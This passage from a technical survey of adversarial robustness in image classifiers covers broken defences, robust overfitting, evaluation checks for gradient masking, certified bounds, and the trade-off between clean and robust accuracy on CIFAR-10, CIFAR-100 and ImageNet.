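Here f gives the logits, D measures the distance between two lists of logits, and λ is the weight. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy at 16/255, a large budget for ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. These figures were for targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label. This is harder for the attacker than causing any error at all.

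Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the developers' released networks. When they increased the number of PGD steps in the developers' code from 20 to 100, accuracy dropped significantly. With their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the images received the label the attacker had chosen. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

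The developers acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The test therefore shows that the released networks are not robust, but it does not check the published figures.

Plots of the loss around individual images suggest why 20 steps were too few. The loss was sometimes lower close to the image and bumpier than in a standard network, so gradient steps made slower progress. With more steps, the attack still found perturbations that produced a wrong label, so training had only made them slower to find.

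Engstrom and colleagues note that logit pairing differs from the min-max loss by including a loss on clean images and by training against targeted perturbations. The clean loss is unlikely to explain logit pairing's failure, because TRADES has one too and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when Zhang and colleagues increased their attack from 20 to 1,000 steps. Pairing logits can also work, since Pan's method penalises the squared difference between clean and adversarial logits and remains robust against AutoAttack. The targeted training attack is a more plausible cause, because it searches for one wrong label at a time and can miss perturbations that would more easily produce another.

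### Robust overfitting

An accurate measurement of sensitivity on the training images can also underestimate sensitivity on new ones. Lee and Chung credit Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) with identifying robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. It can occur with multi-step attacks and develops over many epochs. GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting but not this slower decline, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat the two as separate problems.

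In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues trace the decline to images that are difficult to learn. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and followed the hardest 10,000 and the easiest 10,000. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall rapidly on test images, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. The network was memorising the labels of the hard images, and the effect was stronger with larger perturbation budgets. In ordinary training, test accuracy declined only slightly.

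Logistic regression shows why perturbations make hard images harder still. An image with margin m affects the parameters in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. Suppose a hard image has a margin of 1, an easy one has a margin of 4, and the attack lowers both by 1. The factor rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard image, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy one. Adversarial training therefore adds far more to the influence of the images the network is least able to learn.

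Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The developer measures robust accuracy on validation images after every epoch and keeps the parameters from the best epoch. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) uses 1,000 validation images for CIFAR-10. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is then about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice between neighbouring epochs is partly luck.

Averaging the parameters can help further. In Pan and Yao's experiments, it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training against AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. These figures are all for the best epoch, so averaging helped beyond what early stopping achieved alone.

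Other remedies reduce the pressure to memorise. Lee and colleagues smooth the labels of harder images more, which makes their targets less certain. Distillation can also help, depending on the teacher. Lee and Chung used copies of the same network, saved at different points in training, as teachers. The copy from the most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, but the copy from the end of training, which had itself overfitted, made it worse.

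### A sequence of tests

A developer can start with the checks that need the least compute and stop as soon as one of them fools the network. The first four steps test for several signs of masked gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues.

1. **Use more steps and restarts.** Keep increasing both until robust accuracy stops falling. On one of the ImageNet networks of Wong and colleagues, going from one restart to ten changed robust accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43%, which is a good sign. An FGSM attack should never do better than PGD. If it does, PGD is probably getting stuck.
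2. **Attack without gradients.** Such attacks change the image, check whether the output gets worse and keep the changes that help. They have less information than PGD and should find fewer errors. Random sampling is a cruder version. If 100,000 random perturbations of an image include one that changes the label and PGD finds none, the gradients are misleading.
3. **Transfer perturbations from other networks.** Compute them on a separately trained network and apply them to the one under test. These should also do less damage than PGD on the network itself.
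4. **Increase the perturbation budget.** Robust accuracy should fall steadily and reach 0% when the attacker can change the image without limit. The networks of Xue and colleagues, which kept 70.3% at 32/255, fail this test. Smaller budgets are worth checking too, because a collapsed network can resist a large FGSM step and fail against a small one.
5. **Run AutoAttack.** It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which aims at particular wrong labels, with a search for the smallest successful perturbation and the gradient-free Square Attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under all four. The developer has no settings to choose, so nobody can weaken the attack by accident.
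6. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** AutoAttack is the same for every network. If the defence includes rounding, randomness or a long loop, the attacker needs the changes described above. If training used an unusual sensitivity term, the tester should ask which perturbations its search would miss and look for those.

A defense that passes the first five steps still needs the sixth. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

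RobustBench applies AutoAttack at fixed budgets to every network on its leaderboard, so the scores can be used to compare finished networks. Pan and Yao argue that the scores are a poor guide to training methods, because the leading entries differ in architecture, training time and the amount of synthetic data. So they re-implemented more than twenty fast training methods and tested them with the same networks and settings.

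### A recent defence re-tested

Pan and Yao tested ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024 to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It adds a penalty that keeps the loss close to a straight line around each image. These are average results over three runs on CIFAR-10 for ELLE and three other methods. LIET and SSAT are also single-step methods.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
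|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged parameters | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% |

ELLE's average accuracy against AutoAttack has a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce this average and standard deviation. The same calculation for PGD suggests that the failed run still scored about 37% against a 50-step attack. A developer who trained only that network and tested it only with PGD could easily have accepted it.

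The result shows that ELLE can be unstable, but Pan and Yao used common training settings that may not suit it. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy against AutoAttack was 21.2% and varied much less. Teymourian and colleagues also list it among the methods that stayed robust on their harder datasets but needed more time or memory.

SSAT's three runs agree closely, but its robust accuracy is 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the best methods lose 4 to 6 points. The choice of attack can also change how methods rank. LIET is ahead of multi-step training under PGD but slightly behind it under AutoAttack.

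Testing with AutoAttack can come too late if the developer has already used a weaker attack to choose the network. One of Pan's unprotected runs had 59% accuracy against ten-step PGD on validation images. On test images, it had 25.6% against 50-step PGD and 7.6% against AutoAttack. Pan attributes the gap to memorisation of the validation images, but the validation attack was also shorter and weaker, which may account for part of it.

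### Certified bounds

An attack gives only an upper bound on the strict robust accuracy. Certification gives a lower bound by counting only the correctly classified images for which a calculation proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights, the worst perturbation within the budget lowers the margin only from 2 to 1.04, so no allowed perturbation can change the label.

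For a ReLU network, a solver can use a binary variable to represent whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. It then searches all combinations of these variables for a perturbation that changes the label, or proves that none exists. The number of combinations can double with every ReLU, although a good solver rules out many at once.

Wong and colleagues used this method on small MNIST networks to check whether single-step training with a random start gives real robustness. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the single-step network had 97.5% robust accuracy against a PGD attack and 96.8% verified accuracy. The PGD-trained network had 97.7% and 96.7%. The PGD attack therefore missed errors on about one image in a hundred, and single-step training worked as well as PGD training, which takes more computation.

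The solver could not finish in a reasonable time at a budget of 0.3, the budget used in training, or for networks trained on larger datasets. Faster methods calculate a range for every value inside the network and check whether the range of the true label's score stays above the ranges of the other labels' scores. These ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the calculation can fail to certify a safe image.

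Training can make a network easier to certify, but Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that the robust accuracy guaranteed for larger networks was still well below what adversarial training achieved against attacks. A certificate also covers only its stated norm and perturbation size. Within those limits it rules out gradient masking, because the proof does not depend on an attack finding the worst perturbation.

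## Measuring the cost in accuracy on ordinary images

Robust training nearly always lowers clean accuracy at the perturbation budgets researchers usually test. Robust CIFAR-10 networks published up to 2024 lost about 8 points on average, and the best recent ones lose perhaps 2 or 3. A few papers report robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but only for very small perturbations or against attacks too weak to support the claim.

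### The right baseline

A developer can measure how much a sensitivity term lowers accuracy on ordinary images by training the same network with and without the term, using the same images and the same tuning effort. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports results for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The standard network had 95.28% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, while the one trained on adversarial images generated with PGD had 83.53% and 40.75%. The robustly trained network's clean accuracy was therefore 11.75 points lower, and it made about three and a half times as many errors on ordinary images.

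Many papers compare a new robust network only with older robust ones, so their tables don't show how much robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Comparing the network with the best classifier anyone has trained exaggerates the drop, because that classifier may also have a better architecture or much more training data.

Comparing models with the same architecture helps, but the measured drop in accuracy also depends on how the standard model was trained. *VanillaBench* takes 93.02% as the standard accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is 2.3 points below what Bai and colleagues achieved. Measured against that figure, the drop in their experiment would appear to be 9.5 points.

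### The gap across 186 robust models

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, covers 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard, in four tracks. It subtracts several reference accuracies from each model's clean accuracy:

- the best and the median standard accuracy on the public leaderboards of the website Papers with Code;
- the best standard accuracy up to the year in which the robust model appeared;
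- the standard accuracy of the same architecture, taken from public model collections and the papers that introduced the architectures.

The benchmark used the standard accuracy of a related architecture when none was available for the model's own. Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 90 have an exact match and 94 an approximate one. The last three columns give the average shortfall of robust models, in points.

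| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Below best standard model | Below matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

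Comparing models from the same year barely changes the accuracy gap to the best standard model, because standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.37% in 2019. Comparing models with the same architecture removes more than a third of the gap on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget.

Losses also varied widely around the averages, from 2.2 to 15.8 points among the 41 exact matches in that track. On ImageNet, results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

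The average CIFAR-100 drop of 17.5 points is probably too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, and *VanillaBench* puts it 20.21 points below its approximate match. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure *VanillaBench* uses for this substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and against that reference the model's drop would be 5.6 points. The exact-match average of 14.0 points is safer, although it covers only ten models.

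Other references are too low. For the WideResNet-70-16, the benchmark substitutes the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, and the WideResNet-70-16 could presumably do at least as well. *VanillaBench* reports two cases in which a robust model appears to beat its standard counterpart, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 on ImageNet. Its figures imply a third, also on CIFAR-10, where the most robust ℓ2 model has 95.51% clean accuracy against a reference of 95.34%. Both CIFAR-10 leads come from approximate matches and would disappear against a reference of 96.0%.

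The ImageNet lead comes from a match that the benchmark counts as exact, but some of the ImageNet networks have modified input layers. Many of the reference accuracies also come from an older training recipe, although an improved one was available. Such choices can change accuracy by more than the 0.39-point gain.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget, a WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. No standard accuracy has been published for that architecture. The model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model of any kind and 2.4 points below that of the standard WideResNet-28-10.

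When *VanillaBench* appeared, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Later work has produced models with different balances of clean and robust accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 vision transformer of Huang, Chen and Lin is 1.5 points more accurate on clean images than the RobustBench leader but about 3 points less robust.

### Smaller budgets cost less

Lee and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD at three ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each network at the budget used to train it. Their strongest attack was Adaptive Auto Attack, which chooses its starting points adaptively and stops attacking images that look hard to break. The last column shows how far each network's clean accuracy falls below the 96.0% that *VanillaBench* gives for the standard version of this architecture.

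| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget | Clean points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87.19% | 51.80% | 8.8 |
| 4/255 | 91.78% | 71.96% | 4.2 |
| 2/255 | 94.17% | 83.04% | 1.8 |

Halving the perturbation budget roughly halved the drop in accuracy on ordinary images. The accuracy for standard training comes from a different recipe, so each drop could be off by a point or so, but the difference between budgets is much larger than that. A method that loses almost no accuracy at a budget of 2/255 may therefore have no advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

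### Deep Defense

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, report a sensitivity term that slightly raised clean accuracy on every network they tried. It measures how far each image is from being misclassified. An attack called DeepFool estimates this distance by treating the classifier as linear, stepping to the place where the label would change, and repeating until it does. If Δ is the resulting perturbation, the term is

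λ · Σ exp(−c‖Δ‖/‖x‖) over correctly classified images + λ · Σ exp(d‖Δ‖/‖x‖) over misclassified ones.

The first sum is small when correctly classified images are far from the boundary. Its exponential gives the most weight to the images closest to the boundary. With c = 25, the value for one of the two CIFAR-10 networks, an image contributes 0.61 if a perturbation of 2% of its own length can change its predicted class, and 0.007 if it takes a perturbation of 20%. The second sum pulls misclassified images towards the boundary so that they can cross to the correct side, whereas TRADES discourages any change in their predictions.

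Adversarial training holds the perturbation fixed while it updates the parameters. Yan and colleagues instead write DeepFool as extra network layers and run backpropagation through them, so the update accounts for how the attack will change.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 79.74% to 81.70% for one network and from 89.64% to 89.96% for another. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 went from 69.64% to 69.66%. Each robust network started as a trained standard network and was then trained further, which may explain part of the gain. On the first CIFAR-10 network, two competing defences that started the same way also raised clean accuracy, by 0.7 and 0.9 points.

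The tests used FGSM, DeepFool, an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, and PGD. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget was only 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Robust accuracy rose from 21% to 45% on the first network and from 34% to 51% on the second. At a slightly smaller budget of 2/255, the adversarially trained network of Lee and colleagues had 83% robust accuracy against a stronger attack, but it was a much larger network.

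On the first network, the average perturbation that DeepFool needed doubled, but only from 0.18 to 0.36 in ℓ2 length. RobustBench allows perturbations of up to 0.5, which would be enough to fool the network on many of the images. The small gain in clean accuracy is credible, and so is some gain in robustness. But these networks would probably keep very little accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the paper doesn't test whether making the method strong enough to change that would lower clean accuracy.

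### Shrinking the set of possible outputs

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, add a term that covers every perturbation within the budget. For each image, they calculate a lower and an upper limit for each of the network's output scores. Together these limits form a box that contains every output the perturbations can produce. The term is the volume of the box:

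S = Π (upper limit − lower limit), multiplied over all the labels.

Exact limits would take too long to compute during training, so the method replaces each ReLU with a set of linear inequalities. This makes the box larger than necessary but never too small.

With ten labels, halving every range divides the volume by 1,024, which is why the weight on the term could be as small as 0.000001. On MNIST, training reduced the average volume from 4.6 trillion to about 5,500. If all ten ranges had been equal, each would have shrunk from about 18 to 2.4. A weakness of the measure is that halving all the scores also divides the volume by 1,024, without changing any prediction. The cross-entropy on clean images has to prevent this, because it rises when correct predictions become less confident.

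In the main comparison, error on MNIST test images rose from 0.92% to 2.26%, or 134 more mistakes per 10,000 digits. In a second experiment with a smaller network, it rose from 2.38% to 3.25%. The abstract reports no significant degradation in classification error, but the paper's conclusion mentions a consistent trade-off.

The evidence of robustness is stronger here than for Deep Defense. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of images for which a harmful perturbation might exist, rather than running an attack. That share fell from 96.55% to 12.62% in the main comparison. It is a certified bound, so gradient masking can't explain the drop. But each pixel could change by only 5% of its range, compared with the usual 30% for MNIST. Wong and colleagues' single-step network later had 96.8% verified accuracy at 10%, although they used an exact solver, which gives tighter results. The robustness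 would therefore hold up under current tests for perturbations this small, but the paper's claim to lose little accuracy on ordinary images does not fit its own numbers.

### Neuron sensitivity

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, look inside the network instead of at the image. They define a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change to its output that would change the predicted label. A low value means a sensitive neuron. For neurons that feed directly into the scores, the value for overtaking the predicted label y with another label k is

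(score of y − score of k) / (weight from the neuron to k − weight from the neuron to y).

If the scores differ by 4 and the weights by 0.5, the neuron's output has to change by 8. The sensitivity term penalises large differences between a neuron's weights to different labels and any single neuron that contributes a large share of a score. It requires no attack during training and takes hardly any extra time.

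A CIFAR-10 network trained with the term had 92.9% clean accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the standard model and 78.3% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts succeeded on 49.5% of images against the network trained with the term, 99.9% against the standard model and 50.7% against the adversarially trained one. Taken at face value, these results mean the term gave about the same robustness as adversarial training, with clean accuracy more than 14 points higher.

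Results from a second attack in the same paper contradict this. The attack tries to change one sensitive neuron at a time, and succeeds on an image if any of 16 attempts works. Suri and Evans expected it to be weaker than PGD. It was weaker on the adversarially trained network, where it succeeded on 47.9% of images, but on their own network it succeeded on 66.9%. With only four attempts, it still succeeded on 56.9% of images on their network, more than PGD did.

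They also found that perturbations computed on a standard model often fooled their network. Both results suggest gradient masking. The network may still be weak because the loss term limits only the last layer, so a perturbation can still change many neurons slightly in the same harmful direction. The paper doesn't report results for AutoAttack, and its robustness claim would probably not hold under that attack.

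AutoAttack isn't infallible either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) describes networks with a small trainable part in front of a fixed standard classifier. After about one epoch of training, these networks kept the classifier's accuracy and were unusually resistant to two of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. The paper attributes the resistance to gradient masking, although the networks had none of the obvious components that usually cause it. Testing such networks therefore requires an adapted attack in addition to AutoAttack.

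### Adversarial images that raise clean accuracy

Training on adversarial images can also improve a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, as it did in the early FGSM experiments on MNIST. Xie, Tan and colleagues achieved this on ImageNet with a method called AdvProp (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, 2019). AdvProp trains on clean and adversarial images together but gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network according to the average and spread of the current batch. Both kinds share all the other parameters. After training, the network uses only the batch normalisation layers for clean images.

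AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of a large network by 0.7 points. It also raised accuracy by 7 points on natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, and reduced errors on images with noise, blur and similar damage. These gains are evidence that adversarial images contain useful information for ordinary classification. They do not demonstrate robustness within a perturbation budget, because none of the test images contains a perturbation chosen to fool the network. There is also little reason to expect the network to resist PGD, since the normalisation layers used after training never process adversarial images during training.

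### Improving the loss with the same data

Several recent methods try to reduce the drop in accuracy on ordinary images by treating difficult images differently. *Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, starts from an experiment on images that the network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify with a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Training on these images with this small perturbation or with none made little difference to the network's final robustness, but the choice did affect clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations for all the other images severely reduced robustness.

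The resulting method uses smaller perturbations for the images near the boundary and adds a consistency term:

1. Make two random variations of an image, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Find an adversarial perturbation for each variation.
3. Blend the two altered images in some proportion.
4. Penalise the difference between the prediction for the blend and the same blend of the predictions for the two unaltered variations.

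The aim is to let the network's output change gradually with the image, as long as the label stays the same. In ordinary adversarial training, the target for every altered image is the full correct label.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for min-max training. On a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was almost unchanged and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points. These gains are useful, but the experiments compare robust models only with each other. The standard ResNet-18 of Bai and colleagues is still 11.6 points more accurate on clean images.

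In a comparison with eleven leading methods on CIFAR-10, a version of the new method had the highest average of clean and robust accuracy, at 67.2%. An older method that combines distillation with averaged parameters had an average of 66.9%. Its clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher and its robust accuracy was 1.8 points lower. Many of the competing scores come from other papers, so a difference of 0.3 points in the average means little.

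Lee and colleagues, who smooth the labels of hard images more strongly, report somewhat larger gains. With min-max training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 54.03%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.06 points. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.78% to 63.32% and robust accuracy from 28.05% to 29.68%. Part of the usual drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from inefficient training. The improvements so far are small compared with the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and standard models.

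### More data and larger networks

Generated images and larger networks have narrowed the gap much more. In 2019, TRADES at β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 10 points below a standard network of the same architecture. In 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used the same loss with millions of synthetic images and a larger network, and reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up this method in 2024. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with more computation, partly because some perturbations within the budget change what people see in the image.

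The leaderboard as a whole shows the same trend. In *VanillaBench*, the average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.6% for models published in 2020 to 93.2% for 2023, then fell slightly to 91.4% for 2024. On ImageNet it rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024. Architectures also changed over these years, so data alone can't explain the increase.

A fair baseline for a network trained on synthetic images would be a standard network trained on the same images. *VanillaBench* has no such baseline, and the extra images might raise standard accuracy too. On CIFAR-10 they could raise it only slightly, since standard networks are already at least 95% accurate, so the shrinking gap there is mostly real. On CIFAR-100 they could raise it more, and the ten most robust models still average only 74.9% clean accuracy.

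### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Another way to reduce the cost is to keep both kinds of network and combine their outputs. Bai and colleagues run the image through a standard network with output probabilities p and a robust one with output probabilities q, and predict the label with the highest value of

(1 − α) · p + α · q,

where α is between 0 and 1. An attacker can make the standard network put all its probability on a wrong label, which adds 1 − α to that label. The robust network can outvote this if it prefers the correct label by a large enough margin m, measured as the difference between its two highest probabilities. The mixture is safe if

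α · m ≥ 1 − α, or m ≥ (1 − α)/α.

A margin can't exceed 1, so α has to be at least one half.

With α = 0.6, the robust network needs a margin of 0.67. Suppose that under attack it gives the correct label a probability of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.10, while the standard network gives that wrong label a probability of 1. The mixture gives the correct label 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 and the wrong one 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46, so its prediction stays correct. On an ordinary image, the robust network might give the correct label 0.3 and a wrong one 0.5. If the standard network gives the correct label 0.98, the mixture gives it 0.57 and classifies the image correctly.

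The method therefore depends on robust networks being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the robust network's average margin was 0.77 on images that it classified correctly under AutoAttack and 0.43 on clean images that it misclassified. Standard networks lack this property, since their average margin is 0.998 when PGD causes them to misclassify an image.

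A fixed α already gives a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than adjusting β in TRADES. Bai and colleagues mixed a standard network with a TRADES network trained at β = 6, and could reach about 92.5% accuracy on clean images and about 50% under 20-step PGD. Networks trained with intermediate values of β did clearly worse.

Their full method, adaptive smoothing, trains a small additional network to choose α for each image, with a higher value if the image looks adversarial. An attacker can try to fool this network too, so they included attacks on the whole system in both training and testing. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a version trained only on simpler PGD attacks kept 39.9% accuracy against an AutoAttack adapted to the system, while one trained on AutoAttack examples kept 42.7%. The robust network alone kept 53.1%, so the second version lost about 10 points of robust accuracy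 and gained 6.6 points of clean accuracy.

Adaptive smoothing gave better results with stronger networks. On CIFAR-100, it reached 85.21% accuracy on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack. When Bai and colleagues submitted it to RobustBench, it was the second most robust model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, and its clean accuracy was about ten percentage points higher than any other model's.

Part of that lead comes from the standard network, which was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. That network alone had 91.38% clean accuracy, so adding robustness still lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points. Comparing the mixed classifier with its own standard network matters even more on CIFAR-10. The mixed classifier with the smallest gap in *VanillaBench* has 95.23% clean accuracy, 0.11 points below its approximate architecture match. But the standard network that Bai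 and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had 98.50% by itself, so the drop is about 3.3 points.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the additional network. It reduces the standard network's output to a single vote of size 1 − α, and transforms the robust network's scores so that large margins grow and small ones shrink. The transformation has three adjustable numbers. Once an attack has run on a sample of images, a search over 512 combinations of these numbers finds good values in about ten seconds on a laptop. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy, measured with attacks adapted to the method, was 0.87 points lower.

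Neither method changes what the robust network has learned. The clean accuracy comes from a second network, which has to run on every image. An attacker who can make the robust network wrong or unsure can still fool the mixture.

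## Why robustness and accuracy can conflict

Better methods, more images and larger networks have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard classifiers. The gap can close completely only if there is a classifier that is both robust and as accurate as the best standard one. Theorists have constructed simple tasks where no such classifier exists, and others where one exists but is hard to learn or has to be more complex than a standard classifier. They still disagree about which of these tasks are most like classifying real images.

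### Features that a small change can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues define an artificial task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones.

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. For a given label, all the features vary independently.

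Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01. When y = +1, the average has a mean of 0.03, three standard deviations above zero, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The shift is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1. The strong feature keeps its sign, because reversing it would take a change of more than 1.

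| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No combination of the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

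The factor of 19 comes from the inputs on which the strong feature and the weak average disagree. Without an attack, they disagree almost only when the strong feature is wrong, which happens on 5% of inputs. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features on some of these inputs. The attack makes the two disagree on the other 95% as well, where the strong feature is right, and the classifier cannot distinguish these cases from the original 5%. If it follows the weak features in 80% of disagreements, its clean accuracy is 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 99%, and its robust accuracy is 95% − 0.8 × 95% = 19%.

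The theorem assumes that the strong feature is imperfect, that the weak features have the distribution above, and that the attacker can shift all the weak features at once by twice their mean. It holds for any classifier and any amount of training data, even if the distribution is known exactly.

Standard training on this task produces a linear classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Minimising the loss under attack instead gives every weak feature a weight of zero, so both accuracies equal p. A sensitivity term would work as intended here but would still lower clean accuracy by about five points.

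The drop in accuracy depends on how often the strong feature is right. If it were right 99.9% of the time, ignoring the weak features would barely reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that had little correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. This is evidence that standard classifiers use weak features, but it doesn't establish that the robust features in photographs are too unreliable to replace them.

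### When the budget reaches the other label

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example in the TRADES paper. The input is a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates from one interval of width ε to the next. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. The attacker can move x by up to ε.

The best classifier on clean inputs labels every interval correctly, so its natural error is 0%. But an attack can move any number into an interval with the opposite label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%. No attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

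No classifier has a lower robust error. For example, 0.03 is negative and 0.13 is positive. To be robustly correct on 0.03, a classifier must answer "negative" there, but to be robustly correct on 0.13, it must answer "positive" at 0.03, because an attacker can move 0.13 to 0.03. So it can be robustly correct on at most one number in each such pair. On this task, TRADES approaches the first classifier as β falls towards zero and the constant one as β grows.

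The conflict arises because the perturbation budget is large enough to change the true label. When the attacker moves 0.13 to 0.03, the best clean classifier correctly labels the new value negative. Robust accuracy counts this as an error because it is measured against the original label. Researchers choose budgets for images to avoid such cases, so the example mainly shows the problem with budgets that are too large.

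Classes that merely touch produce a smaller conflict. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) gives an example in which the inputs fill a square with sides of length 1. The left half has one label and the right half has the other, and a share q > 1/2 of the inputs lies on the right. The centre line is the boundary with the highest clean accuracy. The most robust boundary lies ε further left, which protects the more common label but lowers clean accuracy by 2(1 − q)ε.

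With q = 70% and ε = 0.03, moving the boundary raises the clean error from 0% to 1.8% and lowers the robust error from 6% to 3.6%. If a gap of at least 2ε separated the classes, one boundary could make both errors zero.

### Distances between classes

Measurement can partly settle whether such a gap exists in real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) calculated the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest one with a different label. Restricted ImageNet, in the last row, merges some of ImageNet's classes into broad groups such as dogs and birds.

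| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Smallest distance between differently labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

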